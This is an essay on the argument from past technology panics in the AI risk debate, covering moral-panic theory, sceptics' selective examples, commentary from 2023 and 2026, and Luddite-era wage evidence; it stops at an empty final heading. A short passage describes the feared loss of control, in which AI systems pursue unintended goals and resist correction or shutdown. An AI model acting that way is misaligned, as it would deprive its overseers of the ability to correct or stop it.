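# Arguments from past technology panics in the debate over AI risk

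## What the argument from past panics says

The argument from past panics is a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may seriously harm jobs, society or human survival. Risk sceptics, who think such warnings exaggerate the danger, use it to answer the AI critics who make them. They argue that people once feared some earlier novelty, that this fear now looks foolish, and that the fear of AI is therefore probably foolish too.

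In one short version of the argument, kings and queens once saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, but everyone now knows that coffee is safe, so AI will be safe too. The writer Scott Alexander found this argument in an online thread and rebutted it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compares it to reasoning that because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

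The joke works because the coffee argument, at that length, leaves out most of its premises. With all of them in place it is a respectable piece of reasoning:

1. People have raised the alarm over new technologies many times before.
2. In the cases that sceptics cite, the alarm proved false or far too strong.
3. Those cases are typical of past alarms, including the ones that nobody cites.
4. The warnings about AI resemble the past alarms in the ways that matter.

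Therefore the warnings about AI are probably false, or far too strong.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is a question for historians, and a past case may fail to support it for several reasons. Few people may have been afraid at the time, their fear may have been justified, or people may have prevented the harm by acting on the warning. Premise 3 concerns sampling. Anyone who looks for foolish fears will always find some, so a list of them is weak evidence unless the collector also looked for fears that proved justified. Premise 4 is about AI itself, and history alone cannot settle it.

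Because the conclusion includes the word "probably", a single past warning is not enough to establish or refute the argument, whether or not the warning came true.

### Reference classes and base rates

Premises 3 and 4 depend on two terms from forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. A commuter wondering whether tomorrow's 8.15 train will be late might use the last twenty 8.15 trains as the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If four of the twenty trains were late, the base rate of lateness was 20 per cent, which is a sensible first guess at the chance that tomorrow's train will be late.

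But suppose the forecast is for snow. It snowed on four of those twenty mornings, and the train was late on three of those four, so the base rate for snowy mornings is 75 per cent. To choose which class to use, the commuter has to know something about trains and snow as well as the arithmetic. The choice is harder with AI. A sceptic may put it in the same class as the novelties that worried parents, while a critic may put it with the technologies whose own builders warned of disaster, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in both.

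A false alarm is a warning about a danger that turned out not to exist or to be far smaller than the warning implied, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. A missed warning is a sound one that people ignored until the harm occurred, as when a mechanic tells a driver that the brake pads are worn out and the driver keeps driving until the brakes fail. Premise 3 is about the share of all warnings that were false alarms, so the total has to include missed warnings and sound warnings that people heeded, which are easy to forget because no harm followed.

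Alexander lists things that people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that a sceptic who wants to use past panics as a rule of thumb would first have to show that panics are more common than cases of too little worry. He describes showing this as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

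### Three versions of the argument

The four premises set out the track record version of the argument, which holds that fears about new technology usually prove false, so the fear of AI probably will too. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, states this without qualification in a report on AI excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024): "The tech apocalypse never arrives." The report describes a cycle in which a technology becomes ordinary, people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists move on to the next novelty. One of its examples is the magazine *Wired*, which ran an article called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and another called "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer" eight years later. The report treats the second article as a retreat, though "a while longer" seems to postpone the prediction rather than retract it.

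Other statements of this version only list past panics. The list in the blurb for ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from another think tank, runs from books and bicycles to video games and email. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, makes a milder argument. He asks only that people who panic about new technology, or hear others panic, consider the historical context, and adds that the same history is full of hype from promoters. This advice is hard to object to, but it supports much less than the claim that the apocalypse never arrives.

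Someone who thinks the record is mixed can still argue from psychology. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, a study of debates about the internet, collected the psychological claims that this argument uses. People are more comfortable with what they know, and many, especially older people, at first avoid what they don't. They also remember the past as better than it was and give bad news more weight than good. If these claims are true, people will fear a new technology whether or not it is dangerous, so their fear is not evidence of danger.

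The psychological version of the argument does not show that a technology is safe. At most, it removes one reason for worry, that other people are worried, and it does not answer warnings that come with their own reasons. Thierer's treatment of particular fears reflects this. For example, he sets out the fear of violent video games as an argument: such games make children violent; if we allow them, violence will follow; so we should forbid them. Pointing out that parents are nervous would not refute this argument, so he disputes the evidence of a link, points to other possible causes such as family circumstances, notes that children differ, and suggests remedies short of a ban.

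People also have the opposite bias and ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix, as Alexander observes on Astral Codex Ten, and it takes evidence to decide which bias is at work in a given case. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces much of the reaction to new technology to technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. People who believe this tend towards utopian hopes as readily as dystopian fears. A direct test of the psychological version of the argument would compare how much people feared inventions that proved harmful with how much they feared inventions that proved harmless.

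The expertise version of the argument is based on who was afraid. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Thierer quotes, says that parents often see little benefit in the new culture their children enjoy because they do not understand it. Applied to AI, the argument is that the people who feared earlier machines did not understand them, that AI critics do not understand AI, and that the critics' warnings therefore deserve as little weight as the earlier ones. This holds only if ignorance caused the earlier people's mistakes and today's critics are ignorant in the same way.

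That second fact is awkward in the case of the gravest warnings about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) observe in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that the main proponents of catastrophic risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading AI companies. They regard the warnings as a kind of marketing, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be a powerful one, and do not find them more believable because of who makes them. That may be right, but accusing the builders of exaggerating on purpose is different from saying that they fail to understand the machine. Understanding a machine is also different from foreseeing its effects, since an engineer can know exactly how an engine works without knowing what motor traffic will do to a city.

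### Moral panic

Scholars increasingly describe public anxiety about AI as a moral panic. The term has a more exact meaning than its everyday use suggests, and applying it to AI proves less than a sceptic of AI risk might hope. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose members caused disturbances at seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", and it was rumoured that troops were on their way. Five years later the public had almost forgotten both groups.

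Cohen drew a general sequence from this case. A condition or group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype it. Editors, bishops and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The condition or group then disappears, recedes from view, or gets worse. Cohen used the term "folk devils" for the people who come to symbolize the threat.

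The standard textbook, by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, lists five marks of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the culprits, broad consensus, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and fades quickly. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list omits the moral soul-searching and the conviction that the trouble is a symptom of wider decay ("it's not just this"), both of which were essential for Cohen.

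Disproportion is the mark of a moral panic that matters for the argument about AI. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen writes that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. He insists that the term does not imply that the thing never happened or that the reaction is fantasy. He believes that simple research can often reveal such exaggeration. In his hypothetical example, if about 200 people a year make fake claims for asylum, then talk of a country flooded with bogus refugees is out of proportion.

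Garland sees a difficulty in judging whether alarm is disproportionate, because this often means measuring a potential threat as well as actual conduct. The difficulty is acute with the more extreme fears about AI, because future damage can't be counted. Anyone who calls the alarm disproportionate has already judged how large the danger is, so calling it a "moral panic" states the sceptic's conclusion and doesn't provide evidence for it.

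A panic also does not show that the underlying problem is trivial. The problem may turn out to be serious, slight or imaginary. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. His research convinced him that the problem was real and that people were neglecting it.

Cohen wrote mainly about groups of people, but he also found the reactions to each new medium, from comics to computer games, "utterly repetitive and predictable". Later writers focused on panics about technology itself. In *To Catch a Predator?*, Marwick (2008) coined "technopanics" for moral panics over contemporary technology, using as examples the alarm over internet pornography in 1996 and, later, over sexual predators on the social network MySpace. Marwick grants that both panics had roots in legitimate concerns,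 but criticizes legislators for responding with sweeping and misguided bills. Thierer was using the word by 2009. Orben prefers "technology panics", meaning periods when the general population worries intensely about a technology.

Orben's leading example is radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half had a severe addiction to crime and horror on the radio and in films, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Many parents today would be glad if their child listened to a radio play. Orben describes a cycle of four stages: the public becomes alarmed, politicians ask scientists to investigate, the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology, and a newer technology arrives and becomes the new worry before they can guide policy.

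Orben's complaint is that science is slow, though a sceptic can use the radio story to make present worries look silly. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague have since argued that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account, and that AI is among the technologies developing faster than the research.

When the concept was extended from people to machines, it also lost a distinction that Cohen had drawn. He did not count the scare over BSE ("mad cow disease") as a *moral* panic, because he saw it as primarily a matter of technical risk. The fear that chatbots will corrupt the young fits his concept well, but the fear that engineers will lose control of a powerful system is closer to the scare over BSE.

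### Three kinds of feared harm

"AI risk" covers at least three claims. The first is that AI will cause social and moral harm by damaging the way people live and treat one another. Examples are surveillance, the strain that data centres put on local power and water supplies, and lonely people replacing friends with AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or lover). The worries about radio and MySpace are the nearest precedents, at least for AI companions, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite research which found that those initial anxieties were often exaggerated.

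A separate claim is that AI will cause job loss by doing the work that now earns people a living, and that new work will not appear fast enough or will not pay as well. The obvious precedents are labour-saving machines, and the evidence is in wage and employment figures.

Another risk is losing control of AI. Developers may build systems that are more capable than people and pursue unintended goals, and people may be unable to correct these systems or switch them off. The worst result would be human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which the literature calls existential risk. Some of the most respected researchers in the field have given this warning, and thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters calling for a pause or a stop to AI development.

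A good reply to one of these claims may not answer another. The fact that radio serials did children no serious harm has no bearing on wages. If employment recovered after every earlier wave of machinery, that is evidence about jobs, but it does not show whether engineers can control a system more intelligent than they are. Likewise, a perfectly obedient AI could still put many people out of work.

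People can also be sceptics about one claim and critics about another without contradiction. Luccioni and LaCroix think the talk of existential risk is inflated, and one of their main objections is that it distracts from harms they think AI is already doing.

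## Who makes the argument about AI, and which cases they choose

Most of the people who have used this argument since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are investors, columnists and think-tank staff, and their examples overlap a good deal. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used coffee as his example, and the investor Sarah Guo used trains. Others list more examples, and several of them refer readers to the same website.

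### Pessimists Archive

Pessimists Archive is a website that reprints old newspaper articles warning about things that were then new. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, founded it and chooses the clippings. The targets include typewriters, radio, cars and air travel. *We're not all going to die*, a guest essay in Daily Maverick that praises AI optimism, calls all the articles "amusing in hindsight". The most popular posts in the site's newsletter cover a campaign against beepers, another against the Walkman, and a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs.

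Pessimists Archive presents a look back at old fears as "the best antidote to fear of the new", and hopes this will make debates about emerging technologies more rational. It acknowledges organisations that support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

The Pessimists Archive also has well-known admirers, whom its newsletter quotes. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls it "invaluable", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says its history makes the pattern of panics "vividly clear". In November 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng praised it for documenting the alarm over "many beneficial innovations", such as electricity, bicycles and lifts, and wondered whether it would one day feature today's statements about human extinction. The main problem with using the Archive as evidence is that, as Ng describes it, it collects alarms over beneficial innovations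 and leaves out alarms over harmful ones.

Jason Feifer, who hosted the Archive's podcast, tried to explain why the old fears proved wrong. Feifer (2018) argued in the *Washington Post* that a new technology almost never replaces things wholesale, because people fit it into the parts of their lives where it is useful. *Scientific American* once complained that chess robbed the mind of time for nobler pursuits, but people played chess and did other things too. Feifer's explanation is more useful than a list of past fears because readers can ask whether it holds for AI, which it would not if AI replaced human work wholesale.

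### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk and many other technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter was too weak, and wrote in *Time* that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. Within days, the Archive's newsletter published a reply, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), which compared Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine. The world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come.

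McKenzie's best point is that a false alarm can do harm, so it isn't always safe to err on the side of alarm. The governments of India and China took the fear of overpopulation seriously, and the results were forced sterilisation and the one-child policy.

Overpopulation is not a technology, so McKenzie has changed the reference class from new inventions to prophecies of doom. Reason's *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH* (2023) did the same with failed forecasts about species extinctions and the end of cheap oil. This larger class contains more failed predictions, but it also includes the warnings about floods, epidemics and financial crashes that came true. McKenzie also has objections to Yudkowsky that don't depend on whether Ehrlich was wrong. One is that chess is a poor model for a conflict between people and AI, because a program can practise chess against itself millions of times but cannot practise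 acting in the real world that way.

The Center for Data Innovation published the most detailed version in May 2023. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages:

1. **Trusting beginnings.** Few people outside the field know the new tool, and fear stays low until campaigners notice it.
2. **Rising panic.** Journalists compete to make the most outrageous claim, older industries join in, and politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws. The stage ends at the "height of hysteria".
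3. **Deflating fears.** The public starts to use the tool, and it becomes clear that many of the harms will not happen.
4. **Moving on.** People ridicule the old fears, and the campaigners turn to something newer.

Grady and Castro illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers in the late nineteenth century blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides. In the 1920s they also blamed murders on jazz, which records had brought into people's homes, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of the rise in juvenile delinquency to films, but in 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused.

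The evidence doesn't fit the four stages neatly. The American musicians' union feared that records would put its members out of work, and in 1942 it stopped them from recording. Grady and Castro count this fear as unfounded because records did not replace live shows. But the union ended its ban only in return for royalties, so the musicians gained some protection by acting on their fear. Grady and Castro also write in their introduction that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict these earlier technologies, yet their chapter on film describes heavy regulation, including British censors who banned whole films. Few people today would credit the censors with protecting the young, but because film was regulated, the case can't show what happens when a government leaves a feared technology alone.

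They acknowledge that some past concerns were legitimate and that, where a feared harm never came, "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". This concedes more than they seem to notice, since people may have adapted because somebody warned them.

They advise lawmakers to put off any new law aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) until the cycle reaches its last stage, and then to target actual harms. Their concern is a serious one, because frightened legislators write bad laws. Italy had just banned ChatGPT, and members of the European Parliament were drafting late amendments to treat text generators as high-risk whatever their use. But the advice is safe only if the alarm is false. A sound warning never reaches the stage where everyone laughs at it, so a government that followed the advice would still be waiting when the harm arrived. An official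 in the middle of stage two can't tell from the cycle whether a warning is sound.

Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* followed on 6 June 2023, on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He writes that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. But he argues that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern and makes serious problems harder to confront.

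Given that concession, the history alone cannot support his conclusion, and he hardly uses it when he discusses human extinction. He argues instead that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He also asks what observation would prove the AI critics wrong. Critics can reply, also without relying on the history of technology panics, that a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive.

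Andreessen applies the argument from past panics mainly to jobs. He argues that people have feared for their work since the mechanical loom, most recently in an outsourcing panic in the 2000s and an automation panic in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. A week later Vijay Pande, then a partner at the same firm, took up a similar theme in *A.I. fear-mongering won't make the world a better place* (Pande, 2023). He called AI the industrial revolution of our times and observed that "novelty breeds fear".

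### The commentary of 2026

By 2026 the argument was common in newspaper columns, though columnists drew different lessons from it. In May a columnist for The Washington Times (2026) compared the arrival of AI to the change from horses to cars. He granted that people are right to expect AI to widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, since progress has always done so, but he treated that history as a reason to accept the harm.

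George Pitcher, an Anglican priest and former journalist, recommended Pessimists Archive to his readers in September. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) picks odd cases for a sceptic. His favourite is the year 2000 computer bug, which he worked on in the British Cabinet Office. Aircraft did not fall from the sky, he writes, "because we were on top of it". He also cites nuclear energy, and trusts regulated markets to keep AI as safe as they keep power stations. People worked to control both of these dangers. Both are examples of the preparedness paradox, in which successful work against a danger makes it look imaginary afterwards, and they count against Grady and Castro's advice to wait.

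Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) appeared a day later on the Irish site TechCentral. She recalls fears in 1940s newspapers that the first electronic computers would turn humanity into "degenerate serfs", the alarm over "Frankenfood" (genetically modified food), and the Victorian belief that cycling gave women "bicycle face". She also recalls "grey goo", the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume all life on Earth. Drexler later regretted the phrase, and the Royal Society decided that the scenario was too far in the future for regulators to worry about.

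Grey goo is the closest of Boran's cases to the fear of losing control of AI, but it is a weak one. Nobody has built the machines, so the warning is untested rather than false. The same problem largely applies to her example of the mathematician Alan Turing, whom she quotes as expecting machines "to take control". She replies that we are still here, but Turing was talking about machines that did not yet exist. Boran adds that the loudest alarms now come from AI's own architects and calls this genuinely new, though Drexler and Turing were both pioneers in the fields they warned about.

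She does think it reasonable to worry about jobs, and cites an Irish survey in which 71 per cent of respondents worried about theirs, noticeably more than a year earlier. In Grady and Castro's cycle, fear falls as people get used to a tool. This fear was still rising about three years after ChatGPT became available, though Grady and Castro set no timetable and one survey in one country is weak evidence.

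Later that month, Hale and Raney (2026) looked to earlier generations for ways to manage anxiety about AI in *AI has sparked anxiety*, written for the American broadcaster NPR. Those methods are useful whether or not the danger is real. In November the argument came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, presents history as a guide to times that feel unprecedented, and the lesson in her headline is that technology makes lives better, not worse. That claim is about the overall balance of good and harm across all technology, so it can be true even if many particular warnings are also true. Cars, for example, have improved most people's lives and have also killed a great many people.

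Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws a different lesson from some of the same cases, namely that complaints about new media, from print to smartphones, have mostly failed to stop those media from spreading. This may well be right, but a technology can spread and still do the harm that people feared.

Two days before Schlott's article, the historian Rutger Bregman used the track record version of the argument to argue the opposite. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) writes that one group of experts has dismissed AI as hype for a decade and has repeatedly been wrong, while another has made wild-sounding predictions about AI and has repeatedly been right. He used to side with the first group. His reference class is past predictions about AI, which are surely more relevant to the question than past predictions about bicycles.

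But Bregman is choosing cases too. Grady and Castro cite the same camp's record for the opposite purpose, writing that Yudkowsky once predicted the end of humanity by 2021. Predicting how fast AI will improve is also a different skill from predicting how it will affect us, so a good record at the first is only limited evidence of skill at the second.

### The cases they leave out

The table compares the cases that sceptics cite in five of these texts. The last three columns cover well-known dangers that would count against the argument. Doctors reported harm from lead and asbestos long before governments banned leaded petrol and most uses of asbestos, and some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb warned about it from the start.

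| Text | Past fears it cites | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie | Overpopulation | No | No | No |
| Grady and Castro | Books and novels, recorded sound, film, video games, bicycles | No | No | Only in AI critics' comparisons of AI with nuclear war |
| Andreessen, for a16z | Electric lighting, cars, radio, the internet, mechanical looms, outsourcing, automation | No | No | Only in an anecdote about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's guilt and in descriptions of what AI critics would do to stop AI |
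| Pitcher | A network security program, the year 2000 bug, nuclear energy | No | No | Only as something the bug might set off |
| Boran | Early computers, grey goo, genetically modified food, bicycles | No | No | No |

Grady and Castro had a fair reason to choose creative tools as their cases, since generative AI is one and the history of asbestos is irrelevant to novels or songs. That reason would be enough if they applied the lesson only to fears about art and taste, but they also apply it to fears of extinction and tell policymakers that "this time is not different".

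*Does history say AI will kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, aims for a more balanced list by including predictions of harm that came true alongside the usual examples, such as the printing press.

### Selecting on the outcome

A person who collects only cases that ended the same way and then treats that ending as typical is selecting on the outcome.

Suppose that people have issued 100 public warnings about new technologies, and that 60 were false alarms and 40 were sound. Someone who collects only the false alarms ends up with 60 clippings. If only 20 of the warnings had been false alarms, the same collector would have 20 clippings. In both cases every clipping is a false alarm, so a reader who sees only the clippings can't tell whether most warnings fail or most come true.

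This can happen even if the collector isn't strict. Suppose that in the first world he picks up half of the false alarms, because they are funny, and one in twenty of the sound warnings. He then has 30 false alarms and 2 sound warnings, so false alarms make up 94 per cent of his collection but only 60 per cent of all warnings in that world.

The compilers have a good defence because they never set out to draw a fair sample. Freethink, an online magazine that Anslow writes for, describes his Archive as a project "to jog our collective memories" of hysteria about new things. On this view, the public's memory is already biased, because people are reminded of disasters by memorials and films, but fears that came to nothing survive mostly in old newspapers.

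Grady and Castro give an example of such forgetting. The technology critic Tristan Harris argued in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that social media was unlike earlier inventions, since nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. But newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. Harris based his conclusion about the present on a mistaken memory of the past, which old newspaper clippings would have corrected.

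This defence can work when the public has forgotten most of the false alarms, because a one-sided archive can then leave its reader better informed. Suppose that, in the invented world with 60 false alarms and 40 sound warnings, the public remembers 30 of the sound warnings but only 6 of the false alarms. People will then believe that about 17 per cent of warnings are false. Someone who then reads all 60 of the collector's clippings will know of 60 false alarms and 30 sound warnings, and will put the figure at 67 per cent, which is much closer to the true 60 per cent.

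The defence works only because her memory was lopsided. If she had remembered half of each kind, 30 false alarms and 20 sound warnings, she would already have had the right figure of 60 per cent, and the clippings would have pushed it up to 75 per cent. It is hard to say which reader is closer to the real public. Harris's mistake suggests that people forget past panics, but "Luddite" is still an everyday insult two centuries after the Luddites failed. At best, the defence shows that the Archive can correct one kind of bad memory, but the clippings still don't give a base rate.

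### Interests

Several of these authors stand to gain if people worry less about AI. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he also had a political purpose. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. According to Astral Codex Ten, the firm later gave $50 million to Leading the Future, the AI industry's political campaign fund, which started with $200 million. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to ITIF, which describes itself as nonpartisan and says its mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity".

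The sceptics make the same charge against the critics. Grady and Castro point out that a non-profit founded by Yudkowsky received nearly $15 million from a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, between 2016 and 2020. Andreessen says that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". In the standfirst of *The death of humanity* (2026), Messer's whole case is that the end is not coming and that everyone promoting the story has something to sell. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes more calmly that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones and that companies and commentators have learned to exploit this.

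Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in its outcome, including people who contradict each other, so an interest alone can't refute an argument. An investor's stake, for example, doesn't change whether employment recovered after the mechanical loom. Andreessen accepts this in principle. "It isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives," he writes in the a16z essay, shortly before he compares the AI risk movement to an apocalypse cult. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, their survey of sceptical arguments, the AI critics Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) decline to judge whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They prefer to criticise the reasoning, and they consider the past an unreliable basis for predicting the future of AI.

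An author's interests matter more when readers have to take something on trust. Anyone can look up whether newspapers blamed jazz for murder. Readers of a list of past panics most need to know which other cases the author found and left out, but that is much harder to check.

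## The Luddites and industrialisation

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817. Their name is still used as an insult, and Andreessen begins his history of needless fears about jobs with the mechanical loom. Economic historians have done much work to measure what happened to wages in those years, so this fear can be compared with the outcome.

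### The machine breakers

The attacks began around Nottingham among framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked machines called frames. They had served long apprenticeships, and they worked at home or in small shops and largely set their own hours. Then bigger employers brought in wider, faster machines, put untrained workers on them, and paid less for poorer goods. According to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026), the knitters first published letters in the Nottingham newspapers asking the employers to stop. When that failed, they sent threats, then broke in and smashed the machines.

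The Luddites wrote in the name of Ned Ludd, or King Ludd. According to the story, he was an apprentice near Leicester who attacked his frame with a hammer because his master expected too much of him. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR that there is no evidence Ludd existed, and that a mysterious leader was more threatening than no leader.

In December 1811 a London newspaper, the *Statesman*, reported that 20,000 stocking workers had lost their jobs, 900 lace frames had been broken and the government had six regiments in the town, according to RealClearBooks' *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I* (2023). A reward poster from early 1812, which Transformer reprints, describes masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs who entered a house near Nottingham, beat the owner, a framework knitter named George Ball, and broke five stocking frames.

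In Yorkshire the leaders were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. A machine called a shearing frame could now do this job. *Luddite Lessons* (Cassidy, 2025), an essay in *The New Yorker*, opens with the crowd that advanced on Rawfolds Mill in the early hours of 12 April 1812. In Lancashire, cotton weavers attacked steam-driven power looms.

The Nottingham men earned their living on the stocking frame, which was more than two hundred years old, and did not object to the machine itself. They wanted the masters to restore the old rates, stop making shoddy goods and stop giving skilled work to untrained hands, and they often spared the frames of masters who paid properly. They had few lawful ways to press these demands, because unions were illegal and fewer than one man in ten could vote. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining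 by riot". Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, says in the Scientific American interview *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI* that the bargaining worked for about six months and some employers raised wages.

The government then sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the North, and Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron used his first speech in the House of Lords to argue that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven the Luddites to break machines, but the bill passed both houses easily. Merchant puts the number of Luddites hanged in the dozens.

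### What the Luddites understood

The Luddites don't fit the expertise version of the argument from past panics, which holds that people feared earlier machines because they did not understand them. The knitters used frames every day, and the croppers knew what a shearing frame did because it did their job. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, an astronomer's essay on AI, Williams (2026) says they "understood correctly" that their relatively high-status way of life was under threat.

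They also had grounds for doubting that the new machines were better at the work. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2016) reconstructs the speed of the first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, it sent the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The power loom could compete because a factory ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, because the women who worked it earned less than handloom weavers, and because another new machine prepared the thread. But anyone who dismissed the power loom for its speed in 1803 would have been wrong, since by 1860 it had reached 200 crossings a minute.

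Recent history offered a better reason for thinking the Luddites mistaken. In 1779 workers had rioted against machines for spinning cotton into yarn, and their fears had proved largely unfounded. The machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from 2,000 hours around 1780 to 300 by the mid-1790s, but all the cheap yarn had to be woven. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and paid well, so it took in many of the displaced spinners. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) recounts that many economists of the day concluded from this example that machinery would be just as painless in every other trade. This was an early form of the argument from past panics, and although it rested on a real precedent, it proved wrong for the weavers.

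David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, was among those who wrongly believed that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, as he told the House of Commons in 1819. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying that his opinion had changed considerably, and he wrote in a private letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that he changed his mind because of the weavers' distress, which he saw as a member of Parliament, though nobody has found exactly when this happened.

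### Output and wages

Real wages, meaning what wages could buy, are the test of the Luddites' fear. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages did not rise at all from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into wide use. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

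Allen argues that the machines made capital more profitable, so the share of national income that went to profits rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. The owners of capital saved and invested part of those profits, but for decades there was too little capital for the new technology, and they took most of the gains. Once investment had caught up, around mid-century, wages rose in line with output. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and the tariffs on imported grain, all of which made food expensive. If they are right, the machines did less to hold down real wages than Allen's explanation implies.

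*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) is the main challenge to these figures. It recalculated the growth of output with newer data and found a much smaller gap between output per worker and real wages. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by about 16 per cent and real wages by about 12 per cent, so there was little growth for the owners to keep. The gap widened after 1820 and had nearly closed again by 1850.

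Crafts also disputes that labour's share of national income fell. Workers mostly bought food, while Britain increasingly made cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper. He argues that labour's share should be calculated by comparing wages with the price of what the country produced. On that basis, the share was about 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

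Some wage series support an even more optimistic view. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) uses payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day labourer worked. The economic historian Gregory Clark has the highest estimate, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds his wage data more convincing than the older series.

| Estimate for Britain or England, 1780–1840 | Rise |
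|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, as quoted by Allen | 12% |
| Real wages, as used by Crafts | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Even Clark's figures, the most optimistic account, give the Luddites some support. An earlier version of his real wage index for labourers, reproduced in slides on the Bank of England website, stands at 100 in 1760 and 99.8 in 1810, the year before the first attacks. On this account, labourers' real wages were no higher in 1810 than fifty years earlier. The same index reaches 128 by 1830, which suggests that wages began to recover very soon after the frame breaking started.

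The think tank ITIF (2020) used Crafts's figures to answer people who cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that technology does little for the average worker. This is partly fair, because slow growth and greedy owners are different problems. But a 12 per cent rise over fifty years is about 0.2 per cent a year, which few workers would notice. Crafts's better point in industry's favour is that the population was growing so fast that, by the pattern of earlier centuries, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose slightly.

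### The handloom weavers

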